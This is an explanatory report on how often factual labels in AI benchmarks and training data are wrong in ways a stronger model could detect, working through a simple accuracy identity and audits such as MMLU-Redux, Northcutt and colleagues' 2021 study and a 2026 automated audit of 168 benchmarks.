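# How often factual labels are wrong in ways a stronger model could detect

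## What counts as a detectable label error, and how to calculate its frequency

A factual label is the answer or verdict that a dataset records as correct for one of its items, such as option C for an exam question or "true" for a sentence in a fact-checking dataset. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use labels to test a model, by scoring its answers against them, and to train it, by rewarding answers that match. Both uses assume that the labels are correct, but some are false. A label error is detectable when a capable model already has the right answer. The frequency of detectable errors depends on how often the labels and the model are wrong, and on whether they are wrong on the same items.

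Labels can come from people, fixed rules or other models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports that graduate and undergraduate students helped gather the questions and answers of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, from free online sources. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries, three experts scored how faithful each summary was to its article. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a summary was then labelled consistent only if all three gave it 5 out of 5, and inconsistent otherwise. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, as a stand-in for people who may one day have to supervise models smarter than themselves. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item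 Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces some false labels to mechanical labelling rules and others to older datasets whose mistakes were copied unchanged into newer benchmarks (standard test sets).

The frequency of detectable label errors matters because training on them rewards a model for giving answers that contradict its own knowledge. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Afterwards, the model gave false answers in free text, although its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the true ones. The more strongly it had disbelieved the training answers, the more often it misbehaved on unrelated questions. Every answer in the training datasets was false, so how much harm a small share of such labels would do is still an open question.

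### Label errors, flawed questions and grader errors

Suppose a quiz asks which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day, and the label is Saturn. The right answer is Jupiter. The question is sound and only the label is wrong, so this is a label error. It is detectable if a model answers "Jupiter".

Another quiz asks for the capital of Bolivia and offers both Sucre, the constitutional capital, and La Paz, the seat of government. The label is La Paz. The question is flawed because it has no single right answer, so a model that picks Sucre has not found a factual error in the label.

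Suppose the question is the boiling point of water at sea level, the label is 100 °C, and the model answers 373.15 K. A program that compares the two strings marks the model wrong, but this is a grading error, because both answers are the same temperature.

Grader errors are common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring program that gave a model zero for the rope tension P/(3√6) because the answer key (the set of labels for a collection of questions) had the same quantity written as √6·P/18. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers of this sort rejected 14% of correct responses in mathematics. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, which found that 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation.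 Counting every rejection as a real disagreement between model and label would therefore badly inflate the estimated frequency of label errors.

The frequency should count only label errors, but many audits combine them with other problems. Ansari and colleagues use one category, "benchmark error", for wrong reference solutions, ambiguous wording, inconsistent conditions and missing assumptions. Gema and colleagues' protocol has five error types, of which only "wrong ground truth" is clearly a label error. The others are unclear questions, unclear options, no correct option, and several correct options. Land reports that 81% of the items his statistical method flagged were "mislabeled or subjective", a figure that doesn't separate the two.

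Counting badly written questions together with wrong labels can raise the measured error rate more than tenfold. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) counted the two separately in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, for which they cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks. Across the fourteen for which they give both counts, about 3,060 questions in all, they found 310 badly written questions and 26 wrong labels. The combined rate is 11%, but the label error rate is below 1%. The difference is smaller in *RePOPE* (2025), a re-annotation of a benchmark that asks whether an object appears in a photograph. Among the questions labelled "yes", it reports that 9.3% had wrong labels and 13.8% were ambiguous.

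It isn't always clear which category a problem belongs to. Gema and colleagues found an MMLU question about perceived corruption in Ethiopian political parties for which one reputable source supports the label and another contradicts it. Auditors could classify this as a wrong label or as a question that should have named its source, and their choice changes the error rate they report.

### The four cases and the identity that links them

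This calculation excludes flawed questions and grader errors, so every remaining item has one right answer and every comparison of answers is correct. Each item falls into one of four cases, and each letter below stands for a share of all items.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | *a* | *f* |
| **Label wrong** | *d* | *b* |

The quantity to estimate is *d*, the share of items with a detectable label error, where the label is wrong and the model is right. The reverse case is *f*, the share of items where the label is right and the model is wrong.

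The model is right on *a* + *d* of the items, and the labels are right on *a* + *f*. Subtract the second from the first and *a* drops out:

(*a* + *d*) − (*a* + *f*) = *d* − *f*.

So the accuracy gap, meaning the model's true accuracy minus the accuracy of the labels, equals *d* − *f*. *d* is at least as large as the gap, because *f* cannot be negative, and at most the label error rate, because that rate equals *d* + *b*. If the gap is negative, the lower bound is zero, but *d* can still be positive, because a model less accurate than its labellers can be right on some of the items they got wrong.

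Suppose the labels are 90% right and the model is 95% right. The gap is 5 points and the label error rate is 10%, so *d* lies between 5% and 10%. It is 5% if every model mistake falls on an item whose label is also wrong (*b* = 5%, *f* = 0), and 10% if none does (*b* = 0, *f* = 5%). If the labels are 65% right and the model is 90% right, *d* lies between 25% and 35%. The width of the range equals the model's error rate whenever the model is at least as accurate as the labels, because (1 − label accuracy) − (model accuracy − label accuracy) = 1 − model accuracy. A more accurate model therefore gives a narrower range for *d*.

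If the labeller and the model erred independently, *d* would be the label error rate times the model's accuracy, which is 9.5% in the first example and 31.5% in the second, both near the top of their ranges. Independence is a generous assumption, because hard questions are hard for both people and models, and a popular misconception can end up in both an answer key and a model's training text. These correlated errors increase *b* and push *d* down towards the gap. The same problem arises when doctors compare a new test with an imperfect older one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the new test can look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two tests tend to err in the same direction on the same patients.

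*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) provides evidence for cases where the labeller is itself a model. It measures how similar models' answers are beyond what their accuracies alone would produce, and finds that this similarity rises with capability. For human labellers, the overlap with a stronger model's answers is much harder to measure, and it presumably varies by subject.

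### Yes/no labels

With only two possible answers the range collapses to a single number. If label and model are both wrong on a yes/no item, they must have given the same wrong answer. Every disagreement is therefore an item on which exactly one of them is right, and the disagreement rate is *d* + *f*. Add the identity from before, *d* − *f* = gap, and *f* cancels:

*d* = (disagreement rate + gap) / 2.

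In the earlier example, the labels are 90% right and the model is 95% right. If they disagree on 11% of the items, then *d* = (11 + 5)/2 = 8% and *f* = 3%. The labels are also wrong on another 2% of the items, where the model is wrong too. Scored against the labels, the model gets 89%, a point below the labels' own accuracy, even though it is right more often than they are.

The relation is old in the study of classifiers. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) discusses a version by Platanios and colleagues, who calculate how often two classifiers agree from each one's error rate and the rate at which both err. In the example, the agreement rate is 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.89, as expected.

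Auditors usually calculate *d* differently. They collect the disagreements, have someone check them, and report the confirmation rate, which is the share in which the label proves wrong and the model right. Then *d* is the disagreement rate times the confirmation rate, here 11% × 73% = 8%. For yes/no labels, the confirmation rate exceeds one half exactly when the model is more accurate than the labels, because *d* is larger than *f* only then. But the confirmation rate is a poor measure of how many labels are wrong, because an accurate model disagrees with few labels and the wrong ones are concentrated among them. For example, a model that disagrees with 2% of the labels and is right in 90% of those cases has exposed errors in only 1.8% of the dataset. *Stands to Reason* (2025), a study of whether models recognise idioms, reports that human annotators attributed a large proportion of the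 bigger models' apparent mistakes to wrong or ambiguous labels, but cautions that this does not mean a large proportion of the dataset is wrong.

With more than two options, the formula needs a correction because the label and the model can both be wrong and still disagree. Such items raise the disagreement rate without adding to *d*, so the formula overestimates *d* by half their share of all items. The excess is often small because wrong answers tend to coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. At that rate, if a model labelled the data and both it and the stronger model were wrong on 2% of items, they would give different wrong answers on about 0.8%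 of items, and the formula would overestimate *d* by 0.4 percentage points.

A computer can easily count disagreements, but the formula also uses the gap between the two true accuracies, and measuring those requires knowing the correct answers. Platanios and colleagues hoped to calculate error rates from the agreement rates among three or more classifiers with independent errors, but the NTQR paper argues that their solution is incorrect. The practical approach is to check a random sample of items thoroughly, use it to estimate both accuracies, and combine these estimates with the disagreement rate from the full dataset.

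### Three meanings of "detect"

So far, "detect" has meant only that the model answers correctly without seeing the label, which is what *d* counts. This is a weak sense of the word, because no one has to notice the error, but it can be used for screening. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave medical exam questions to twelve models, took the questions that all twelve got wrong according to the answer key, and flagged those on which at least eight gave the same answer.

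Flagging a wrong label is a different ability from knowing the right answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, kept only replacements that all thirteen of their models had identified as incorrect, and told the models to grade other answers by the reference supplied. They measured grading accuracy by whether a model followed the reference. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it kept overriding the reference with its own knowledge, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Lee and colleagues treat the overriding as a failure, which is fair given the instructions. For finding wrong labels, however, GPT-4o's behavior is more useful, because GPT-5 had the right answers but mostly followed the reference as instructed.

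Other experiments have found similar deference. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models that graded students' physics answers alongside a deliberately false solution sometimes gave almost no marks to correct work. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), researchers changed only one value in a reference text to a wrong one, and the judging models' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points on two benchmarks. Asking models directly about errors was not reliable in 2024 either. When Gema and colleagues asked models that year whether MMLU items were sound, GPT-4 Turbo with a plain instruction caught 23% of the faulty ones, and the best result without outside reference texts was 49%. Those models have long been superseded, but a flagging rate still depends on the prompt and the model's deference as well as its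 knowledge, and it can fall far below *d*.

In the most demanding sense, a label error is detectable only if the stronger model is confident enough to act on its disagreement with the label, by correcting the label or resisting it during training. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favours confident predictions, so that the strong model would disagree with its weak supervisor where the supervisor was wrong. On language tasks, plain training on the weak labels had typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels. Training with the extra term recovered nearly 80%.

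A model can be confident and wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judging model that named Steve Carell as the voice of a character in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called this well documented, when the correct label was Johnny Depp. A developer who acts on conflicts will therefore override some correct labels (*f*) along with the wrong ones (*d*). In the yes/no example, overriding the label at every disagreement would repair 8% of the items and spoil 3%, for a net gain of 5 points, which equals the accuracy gap. If the model is confident on 7 of those 8 points and on 1 of the 3, overriding only the confident conflicts gains 6 points. So the usable share depends on how well the model's confidence separates *d* from *f*, which can't be determined from the two accuracy figures.

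### Who decides which answer is right

Calculating any of these shares requires someone who can tell the right answer from the wrong one. This process, called adjudication, has two common forms. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, used both: trained medical professionals judged the disputed passages, and fact-checkers separately compared them with authoritative published sources. The first form depends on the expert's memory and judgement, while the second requires a source that settles the matter.

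Older audits relied on majority votes among laypeople. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), five paid online workers reviewed each suspect item and chose the given label, the label an algorithm had predicted, both, or neither. If fewer than three chose the given label, the item counted as an error. In the terms above, a majority for the predicted label puts the item in *d*, a majority for "neither" puts it in *b*, and a majority for "both" makes it a flawed question. The reported error total includes all three groups and the items with no majority, so it is larger than *d*.

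Adjudicators make mistakes too, and few audits measure how many. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which concerns image labels, did so by having its annotator judge images whose true labels the researchers knew. The annotator called none of the correct labels wrong (a false-alarm rate of 0%) but passed 29% of the wrong labels as correct (the miss rate). The corrected share of wrong labels is the observed share minus the false-alarm rate, all divided by one minus the sum of the two error rates. With this annotator's error rates, an observed *d* of 10% becomes 14%. The correction is rough because the miss rate rests on only 14 wrong labels.

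Adjudicators can also be biased toward the models. In the audit by Atasoy and colleagues, two computer scientists re-examined disputed summaries and could see the original label and both models' written reasons. If they disagreed, the label was decided by a majority of five verdicts, including one from each model. A model's fluent but mistaken explanation can persuade an adjudicator, which moves the item from *f* to *d*.

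Like nearly all such audits, that one checked only the items on which the label and the two models did not all agree, and assumed the remaining labels were true. Medical researchers call this design discrepancy analysis, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that it is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. In the yes/no example, a perfect adjudicator of the disagreements would find the 8% of items on which only the label is wrong and the 3% on which only the model is wrong. But the 2% on which both give the same wrong answer would pass as correct, so the audit would report that the labels are 92% right and the model 97% right, when the true figures are 90% and 95%. The gap between the two accuracies and *d* would still be correct, but the label error rate would be too low, and the model would wrongly appear able to expose every bad label. Vendrow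 and colleagues inspected only the items on which at least one of several models disagreed with the label, so they call their error counts a lower bound.

Some of those shared errors may come from the labels, because a model trained on a benchmark's wrong answers can reproduce them. Land found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels he had detected, compared with 38% for its peers, which is consistent with having been trained on them. For a model like that, *d* is smaller than you would expect from its general knowledge.

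Using other models to settle the disputes is unreliable because models share errors. Kim and colleagues show that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. It would overrate a weaker model's labels for the same reason. Using a larger panel of models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

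## Audits covering many datasets

Audits of many datasets have found wrong labels on roughly 1% to 3% of items on average, with rates in individual datasets ranging from almost zero to more than 5%. Most of these figures are undercounts, because the auditors usually checked only items that a model had flagged as suspicious. Headline figures are often much higher, up to 84%, because they include other faults or cover only the flagged items.

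### Ten datasets in 2021

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for errors in ten widely used datasets: six of images, three of text and one of sound clips. The largest, QuickDraw, has 50 million doodles, too many to check by hand, so they used a model to pick out possible errors.

For each dataset, they trained a classifier that gives every item a probability for each possible label. They used cross-validation, so the classifier scoring an item had not seen that item's label during training. From these probabilities they estimated a table of mix-ups, which lists for every pair of classes the share of items that carry the first label but belong to the second class. The method assumes that the chance of each mix-up depends only on the true class, so every photo of a tiger is equally likely to be mislabelled as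 a cheetah, and less likely to be mislabelled as a CD player. Adding up the mix-ups gives the estimated number of wrong labels.

To identify these items, they took the classifier's probability for each item's given label and subtracted its highest probability for any other label. A photo labeled "cheetah" scores −0.85 if the classifier gives 5% to cheetah and 90% to tiger. They selected the lowest-scoring items as candidates, choosing as many as the estimated number of errors. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 5,440 of 50,000 photos became candidates.

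People then checked the candidates by the five-worker vote described earlier. Each worker saw the item beside clear examples of both the given class and the class the model predicted. The workers checked random samples of 2,500 candidates from QuickDraw and 1,000 from a set of Amazon reviews, and all the candidates from the other eight datasets.

The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% in QuickDraw, with ImageNet at 5.83%. The workers confirmed 51% of the candidate errors on average, ranging from 15% in MNIST to 90% in the sound clips. A label flagged by a classifier was therefore much more likely to be wrong in some datasets than in others.

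The 3.3% includes items on which no majority of workers backed the model's label. In a set of IMDB film reviews, 725 items counted as errors, but a majority backed the model's label on only 173, or 0.7% of the dataset. Northcutt and colleagues give this breakdown for nine of the ten datasets. Across those nine, the error rate averages 3.5%, or about 1.7% if only errors on which a majority backed the model's label are counted.

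These labels record which object is in a photo, which digit someone wrote, or whether a review is favourable, and few are facts in the ordinary sense. A layperson can settle most such questions by looking, but can't check a chemistry answer that way. The 2021 error rates are therefore a poor guide to error rates in factual answer keys.

On the mislabelled items in the same datasets, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. They had learned the datasets' systematic mistakes from the training labels. This matters for factual labels as well, because a more capable model doesn't necessarily find more errors if it has trained on labels of the same kind.

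The method also missed many wrong labels. People have since relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet images from scratch, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong by that relabelling, almost twice the rate found by checking candidates. The two projects used different rules for calling a label wrong, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the relabelling used the more lenient rule for images showing several classes. It counted a label as correct if its class was any of those in the picture.

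### Questions that better models get "wrong"

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in nine language-model benchmarks without training a classifier. For each benchmark, they took the results of 40 to 91 models from HELM, a public leaderboard, and used only whether each model's answer matched the label on each question.

Their method assumes, as most leaderboards do, that a model's total score adequately summarizes its ability. If so, the probability that a model of ability θ gets question *j* right is σ(θ − *z*), where *z* is the question's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Under this formula, which psychologists call the Rasch model, a better model is more likely to be right on every question. Results on any two sound questions should therefore never be negatively correlated across models.

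When a label is wrong, strong models are marked wrong for giving the right answer, while weaker models sometimes get credit for choosing the wrong option. For example, one question in MMLU's computer security section asks which of four properties is not a classic security property. The label is "availability", which is one of the three classic properties, and the right answer is "correctness".

Truong and colleagues ranked the questions by their average correlation with all the others, and reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark. Two licensed medical professionals checked the three medical sets, a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment checked the two mathematics sets, and a native speaker checked a set of Thai exams. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the reviewers found faults in 84% of the 50 questions.

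Sound questions can also show a negative correlation and look suspicious, for example when a benchmark tests two unrelated skills and models that are good at one are poor at the other. The method needs many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations.

The reviewers counted ambiguous questions and grading problems as well as incorrect answer keys, so the 84% is not a rate of wrong labels. One of the nine benchmarks also tests whether models refuse harmful requests, which has little to do with facts. Even the "incorrect answer key" category includes a question that is flawed rather than mislabelled, because it asks for a factorisation of 36 − 9*x*² and offers three correct ones.

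In a separate check, people inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found about 30 faulty ones. Only one had a wrong answer key, which is 3.3% of the faulty questions and 1% of those inspected. Another 93.3% of the faulty questions had grading problems, such as a program that accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

That figure may still be low, because the reviewers found 16 more faulty questions in GSM8K that Vendrow and colleagues had missed when they revised the dataset.

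### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used a model to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They took some of the benchmarks from the release reports of five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, keeping only those that appeared in at least two reports. The others came from papers that NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted in 2025.

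One agent downloaded each benchmark and recorded where its questions, reference answers and scoring code were. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, then opened the files for each task and looked for faults. It had to cite evidence for every finding and rate the finding's severity. A competent person could work around a minor fault with some effort, while a major fault makes the task practically unsolvable or its scoring unfair. The average cost was about $0.60 per task.

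The agent found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major faults was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and highest in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%). Individual benchmarks varied even more. The agent found no major faults in 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but 142 in a sample of 500 from SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions.

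Wang and colleagues sorted the faults into three types:

- Instruction faults, where the question is unclear or incomplete. They made up 65% of the major faults in mathematics and 69% in science.
- Environment faults, where the software or files that the task needs are missing or don't match the question. They were close to zero in mathematics and science, and more common where an agent has to operate a computer.
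- Evaluation faults, where the scoring is too strict, too loose or simply wrong. They made up 51% in safety and 57% in retrieval, which covers tasks that involve searching documents.

Wrong labels are evaluation faults, but Wang and colleagues don't count them separately from badly designed tests. Their figures can still be used to calculate an upper limit. In mathematics, the agent reported 490 major faults across 3,060 tasks. If 65% were instruction faults, at most 35% were evaluation faults, so the agent reported wrong labels on at most about 6% of the tasks. The same calculation for science gives about 11%. The real shares must be lower, since some evaluation faults are in the scoring program.

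One confirmed example of a detectable label error comes from MMMU-Pro, an image-question benchmark that developers have used to advertise their models. The question shows a painting by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of place it was made for. The label is "royal palace", but the painting is his *Annunciation* in the convent of San Marco in Florence, so the right answer is "religious institution", which is one of the options.

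Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. All 56 came from twelve of the benchmarks that developers cite, and none of those twelve is a medical or safety benchmark. The reviewers therefore did not directly check any findings behind the audit's two highest rates, 41.5% and 42.2%, and those rates deserve less trust than the rest.

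The audit also misses problems. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 problems. A version of the audit that could also read recordings of agents attempting the tasks found 14 of them.

The agent also sees the reference answer, so it may defer to a wrong one, as the judging models described earlier did.

An audit of Arabic benchmarks in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, comes closer to counting wrong labels. The model's developers removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. For about half of these, at least two judges said the reference answer was incorrect, which puts wrong labels at around 2.6% of all items. The share of items removed ranged from 0.6% in a set about Arab culture to 18.2% in a medical one. Translated benchmarks were especially prone to faults, because a translation can change which answer is correct.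 The audit could not detect faults in items that all the selected models had answered correctly.

### Random samples and suspicious items

These audits express their results as percentages of different things:

| Audit | Headline rate | Share of which items | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 3.3% | All items, but people checked only the candidates | Fewer than three of five workers chose the label |
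| Truong and colleagues | Up to 84% | The 50 most suspicious questions in a benchmark | Ambiguity, wrong key or grading problem |
| Wang and colleagues | 25.7% | All audited tasks | Any major fault |
| *Jais 3* | 5.3% | All items, but faults went undetected where every model was right | Fault in the question, options or answer |
| *Hard or Mislabeled?* | 61% | Images that all 66 classifiers got wrong | Labelled class absent from the image |

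Auditors can estimate how common errors are in a whole dataset by checking a random sample. If they sample only suspicious items, they estimate the fraction of those items that are mislabeled. Like the confirmation rate, this fraction can be high even when errors are rare, and it depends on how many items the auditors flag as suspicious.

The share of wrong labels can rise steeply when an audit looks only at images that classifiers get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, 11.1% of the ImageNet labels are wrong, but the share is 28% among images that one particular classifier gets wrong and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers get wrong.

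This kind of selection has affected a published benchmark. The builders of ImageNet-Hard kept images that a model had failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label. For the other half, which includes sketches and photographs from other collections, one annotator judged a sample and found 41% wrong among the 143 images he or she could decide. Together that makes about 36%. Selection by failure doesn't always have this effect, though. The builders of ImageNet-A also kept images that models had failed, but they then had people pick out the clear ones, and its error rate of about 10% is no higher than ImageNet's. (The same selection among exam questions is a known problem for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions.)

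A simple average of the two kinds of rate doesn't describe any group of items, so they can be combined only by weighting each by the share of the dataset it covers. Land and Bikel provide figures for an example. They gave about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks to 114 models. For each item, they checked whether the results fitted better if a very strong model would always match the label or never match it, and they flagged the item if "never" fitted better. After removing items on which the models' answers carried no information, they had 19,164 left and flagged 874 of them.

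Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The plain average of these two rates is 42%. But the flagged items are only 4.6% of the total, so the correct calculation is

0.046 × 81% + 0.954 × 3% ≈ 6.6%.

GPT-5.4 reached the verdicts behind these percentages by weighing the judgements of several strong models, so the percentages leave out any errors that those models share. Many of the items ask which of two responses is better, which is often not a factual question. The 6.6% is therefore a rate of doubtful labels in general rather than factual errors specifically.

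In the calculation, flagged items contribute 3.7 points and unflagged items 2.9, so more than 40% of the doubtful labels were on unflagged items. Other screens miss a larger share. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several warning signs on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had marked as flawed. Each sign found flawed questions at a higher rate than random selection, but caught only two to four of the nine.

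An auditor who wants a base rate must therefore also check a large random sample of the items that nobody suspects. If 3 of 100 such items are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. With 30 wrong out of 1,000, it narrows to between 2.0% and 4.3%.

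## MMLU: exam questions re-checked by experts

MMLU is one of the few large benchmarks for which experts have checked a random sample of questions from every subject. About 1.4% of its questions are sound but have a wrong answer in the key. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, probably answered most of these correctly, but models did badly that year when they were shown the key and told to look for errors.

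### Where the answers came from

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional psychology. The psychology questions, for example, come from practice material for a licensing exam. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, got 34.5% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

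The students who built MMLU copied its answers from textbooks, exams and quiz sites. Mistakes occurred both in the sources and in the copying. Gema and colleagues traced some wrong formal logic answers to the website that published them, but in electrical engineering they found two answers that were right on the source website and are wrong in MMLU.

Many of the copying mistakes are on easy questions. One virology question asks what to call a virus outbreak that starts suddenly and spreads around the world. The right option is "pandemic", but the answer key marks a different one. Another question asks for the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks. The textbook's answer is to rebuild medical infrastructure and train staff, while MMLU's is to send European and American army teams to West Africa. The textbook's author knew the answer, so a model can be right where the label is wrong without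 knowing more than an expert. MMLU's error rate therefore largely measures careless copying, and it can't show how often experts are mistaken.

### Five kinds of fault

For the MMLU-Redux dataset, fourteen experts re-checked 100 randomly chosen questions per subject, looking up the original source when they could find it. The first release, in 2024, covered 30 subjects. The version Gema and colleagues published in April 2025 covers all 57, for a total of 5,700 questions.

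For each item, the experts first checked whether the question was clear and complete, then whether the options were, and then how many options were correct. They compared the correct option with the key only if there was exactly one. A "wrong key" in MMLU-Redux is therefore a label error on a sound question. A badly worded question with a wrong key counts only as badly worded, so the wrong-key count leaves out some false labels.

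These are the counts from the first release, with four subjects shown separately:

| Result | 30 subjects | Virology | College chemistry | Professional law | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2,742 | 43 | 75 | 82 | 87 |
| Unclear question | 85 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Unclear options | 24 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No correct option | 30 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Several correct options | 35 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
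| Wrong key | 84 | 33 | 21 | 2 | 1 |

Many of the flawed questions lost information when they were added to the dataset. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it. Some chemistry questions originally had five options, and the students dropped the fifth, which was the correct answer, to fit MMLU's four-option format.

Gema and colleagues report that more than 9% of the questions in the first release are faulty, although their counts add up to 258 of 3,000, or 8.6%. They estimate 6.49% for the whole of MMLU, which is lower because most of the subjects they added later have fewer faults. The experts found no faults in prehistory or medical genetics, for example, but 17 in human sexuality.

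Wrong answer keys are much rarer, affecting 84 of the 3,000 questions in the first release (2.8%) and an estimated 1.42% of the whole of MMLU. The 1.42% is the upper limit for *d*, the share of items on which the label is wrong and the model is right.

The wrong keys are also spread very unevenly across subjects. Virology and college chemistry account for 54 of the 84, and 14 of the 30 subjects have none, so an average over subjects describes few of them well. (The paper gives both 30% and 33% for virology, but the table of counts has 33, the only one of the two that makes the row add up to 100.)

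The estimate for the whole of MMLU depends heavily on a few large subjects. Professional law has 1,534 questions, about a tenth of the total, and the experts found two wrong answer keys in their sample of 100. That result is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%. If the rate in law were 7%, the overall rate would be half a percentage point higher.

### How often GPT-4o knew better

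In virology, GPT-4o matched the answer key on 39 of the 43 sound questions, or 91%. On all 100 questions, it scored 56% in the first release of the paper and 60% in the later version. Someone who answered every question correctly would score at most 67%, because 33 of the answers in the key are wrong.

GPT-4o's scores limit how many of the 33 wrong keys it can have agreed with. If it matched the key on 56 questions, 39 of them sound, then it matched the key on 17 faulty ones. At most, all 17 had wrong keys, so it contradicted at least 16 of the 33 wrong keys and possibly all of them. With the later score of 60%, the minimum falls from 16 to 12.

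If GPT-4o was as accurate on the questions with wrong keys as on the sound ones, it answered about 30 of the 33 correctly. In that case *d* would be 30% of the virology questions, far higher than in the rest of MMLU. The scores don't prove this, because a model that contradicts a wrong key may have chosen one of the two other wrong options, and average scores don't show which option it chose.

A weaker conclusion, that GPT-4o was more accurate than the answer key on the virology questions with one right answer, is close to certain. There are 76 such questions after the flawed ones are removed, and the key is right on 43 of them. GPT-4o was right on 39 of those 43, so it only had to get five of the other 33 right to be more accurate than the key.

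College chemistry gives tighter limits because 21 of its 25 faulty questions have wrong keys. GPT-4o scored 61% on all 100 questions and was right on 53 of the 75 sound ones, so it matched the key on eight of the faulty ones. Up to four of those matches could be on questions that are faulty for another reason, so GPT-4o agreed with between four and eight of the wrong keys and contradicted between 13 and 17.

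These two subjects give a rough estimate of *d* for all of MMLU. GPT-4o correctly answered 71% of the sound questions in chemistry and 91% in virology. If its accuracy on questions with wrong answer keys is in the same range, *d* is between 1.0% and 1.3%.

Newer models can raise this figure only slightly. On LLM Stats' *MMLU-Redux* leaderboard, last updated in June 2026, the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was second with 94.9%. At that accuracy *d* would be about 1.35%, almost the limit of 1.42%. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports average model accuracy of 79% on MMLU and 81% on MMLU-Redux with its corrected labels, which fits a low rate of wrong keys.

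### Looking for errors with the key in view

The estimates so far use answers that models gave without seeing the key. In 2024, Gema and colleagues tested the separate skill of flagging errors, using GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They showed each model a question, its options and the key, and told it to reply "ok" or "not ok". Some prompts included worked examples or instructions to reason step by step, and others included passages from Wikipedia or a collection of web text.

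Two measures describe such a test. Recall (*R*) is the share of faulty questions that the model flags, and precision (*P*) is the share of flagged questions that are really faulty. The F2 score combines them and gives recall more weight, on the grounds that missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm:

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*).

Claude 3 Opus with Wikipedia passages had the best F2 score of 2024, 41.9 out of 100. Its recall was 83%, but its scores imply a precision of only about 15%. If 86 of 1,000 questions were faulty, as in the first release, a model with those rates would catch 71 of them and also flag about 400 sound questions. A program that flagged every question would have an F2 score of about 32, only about 10 points lower.

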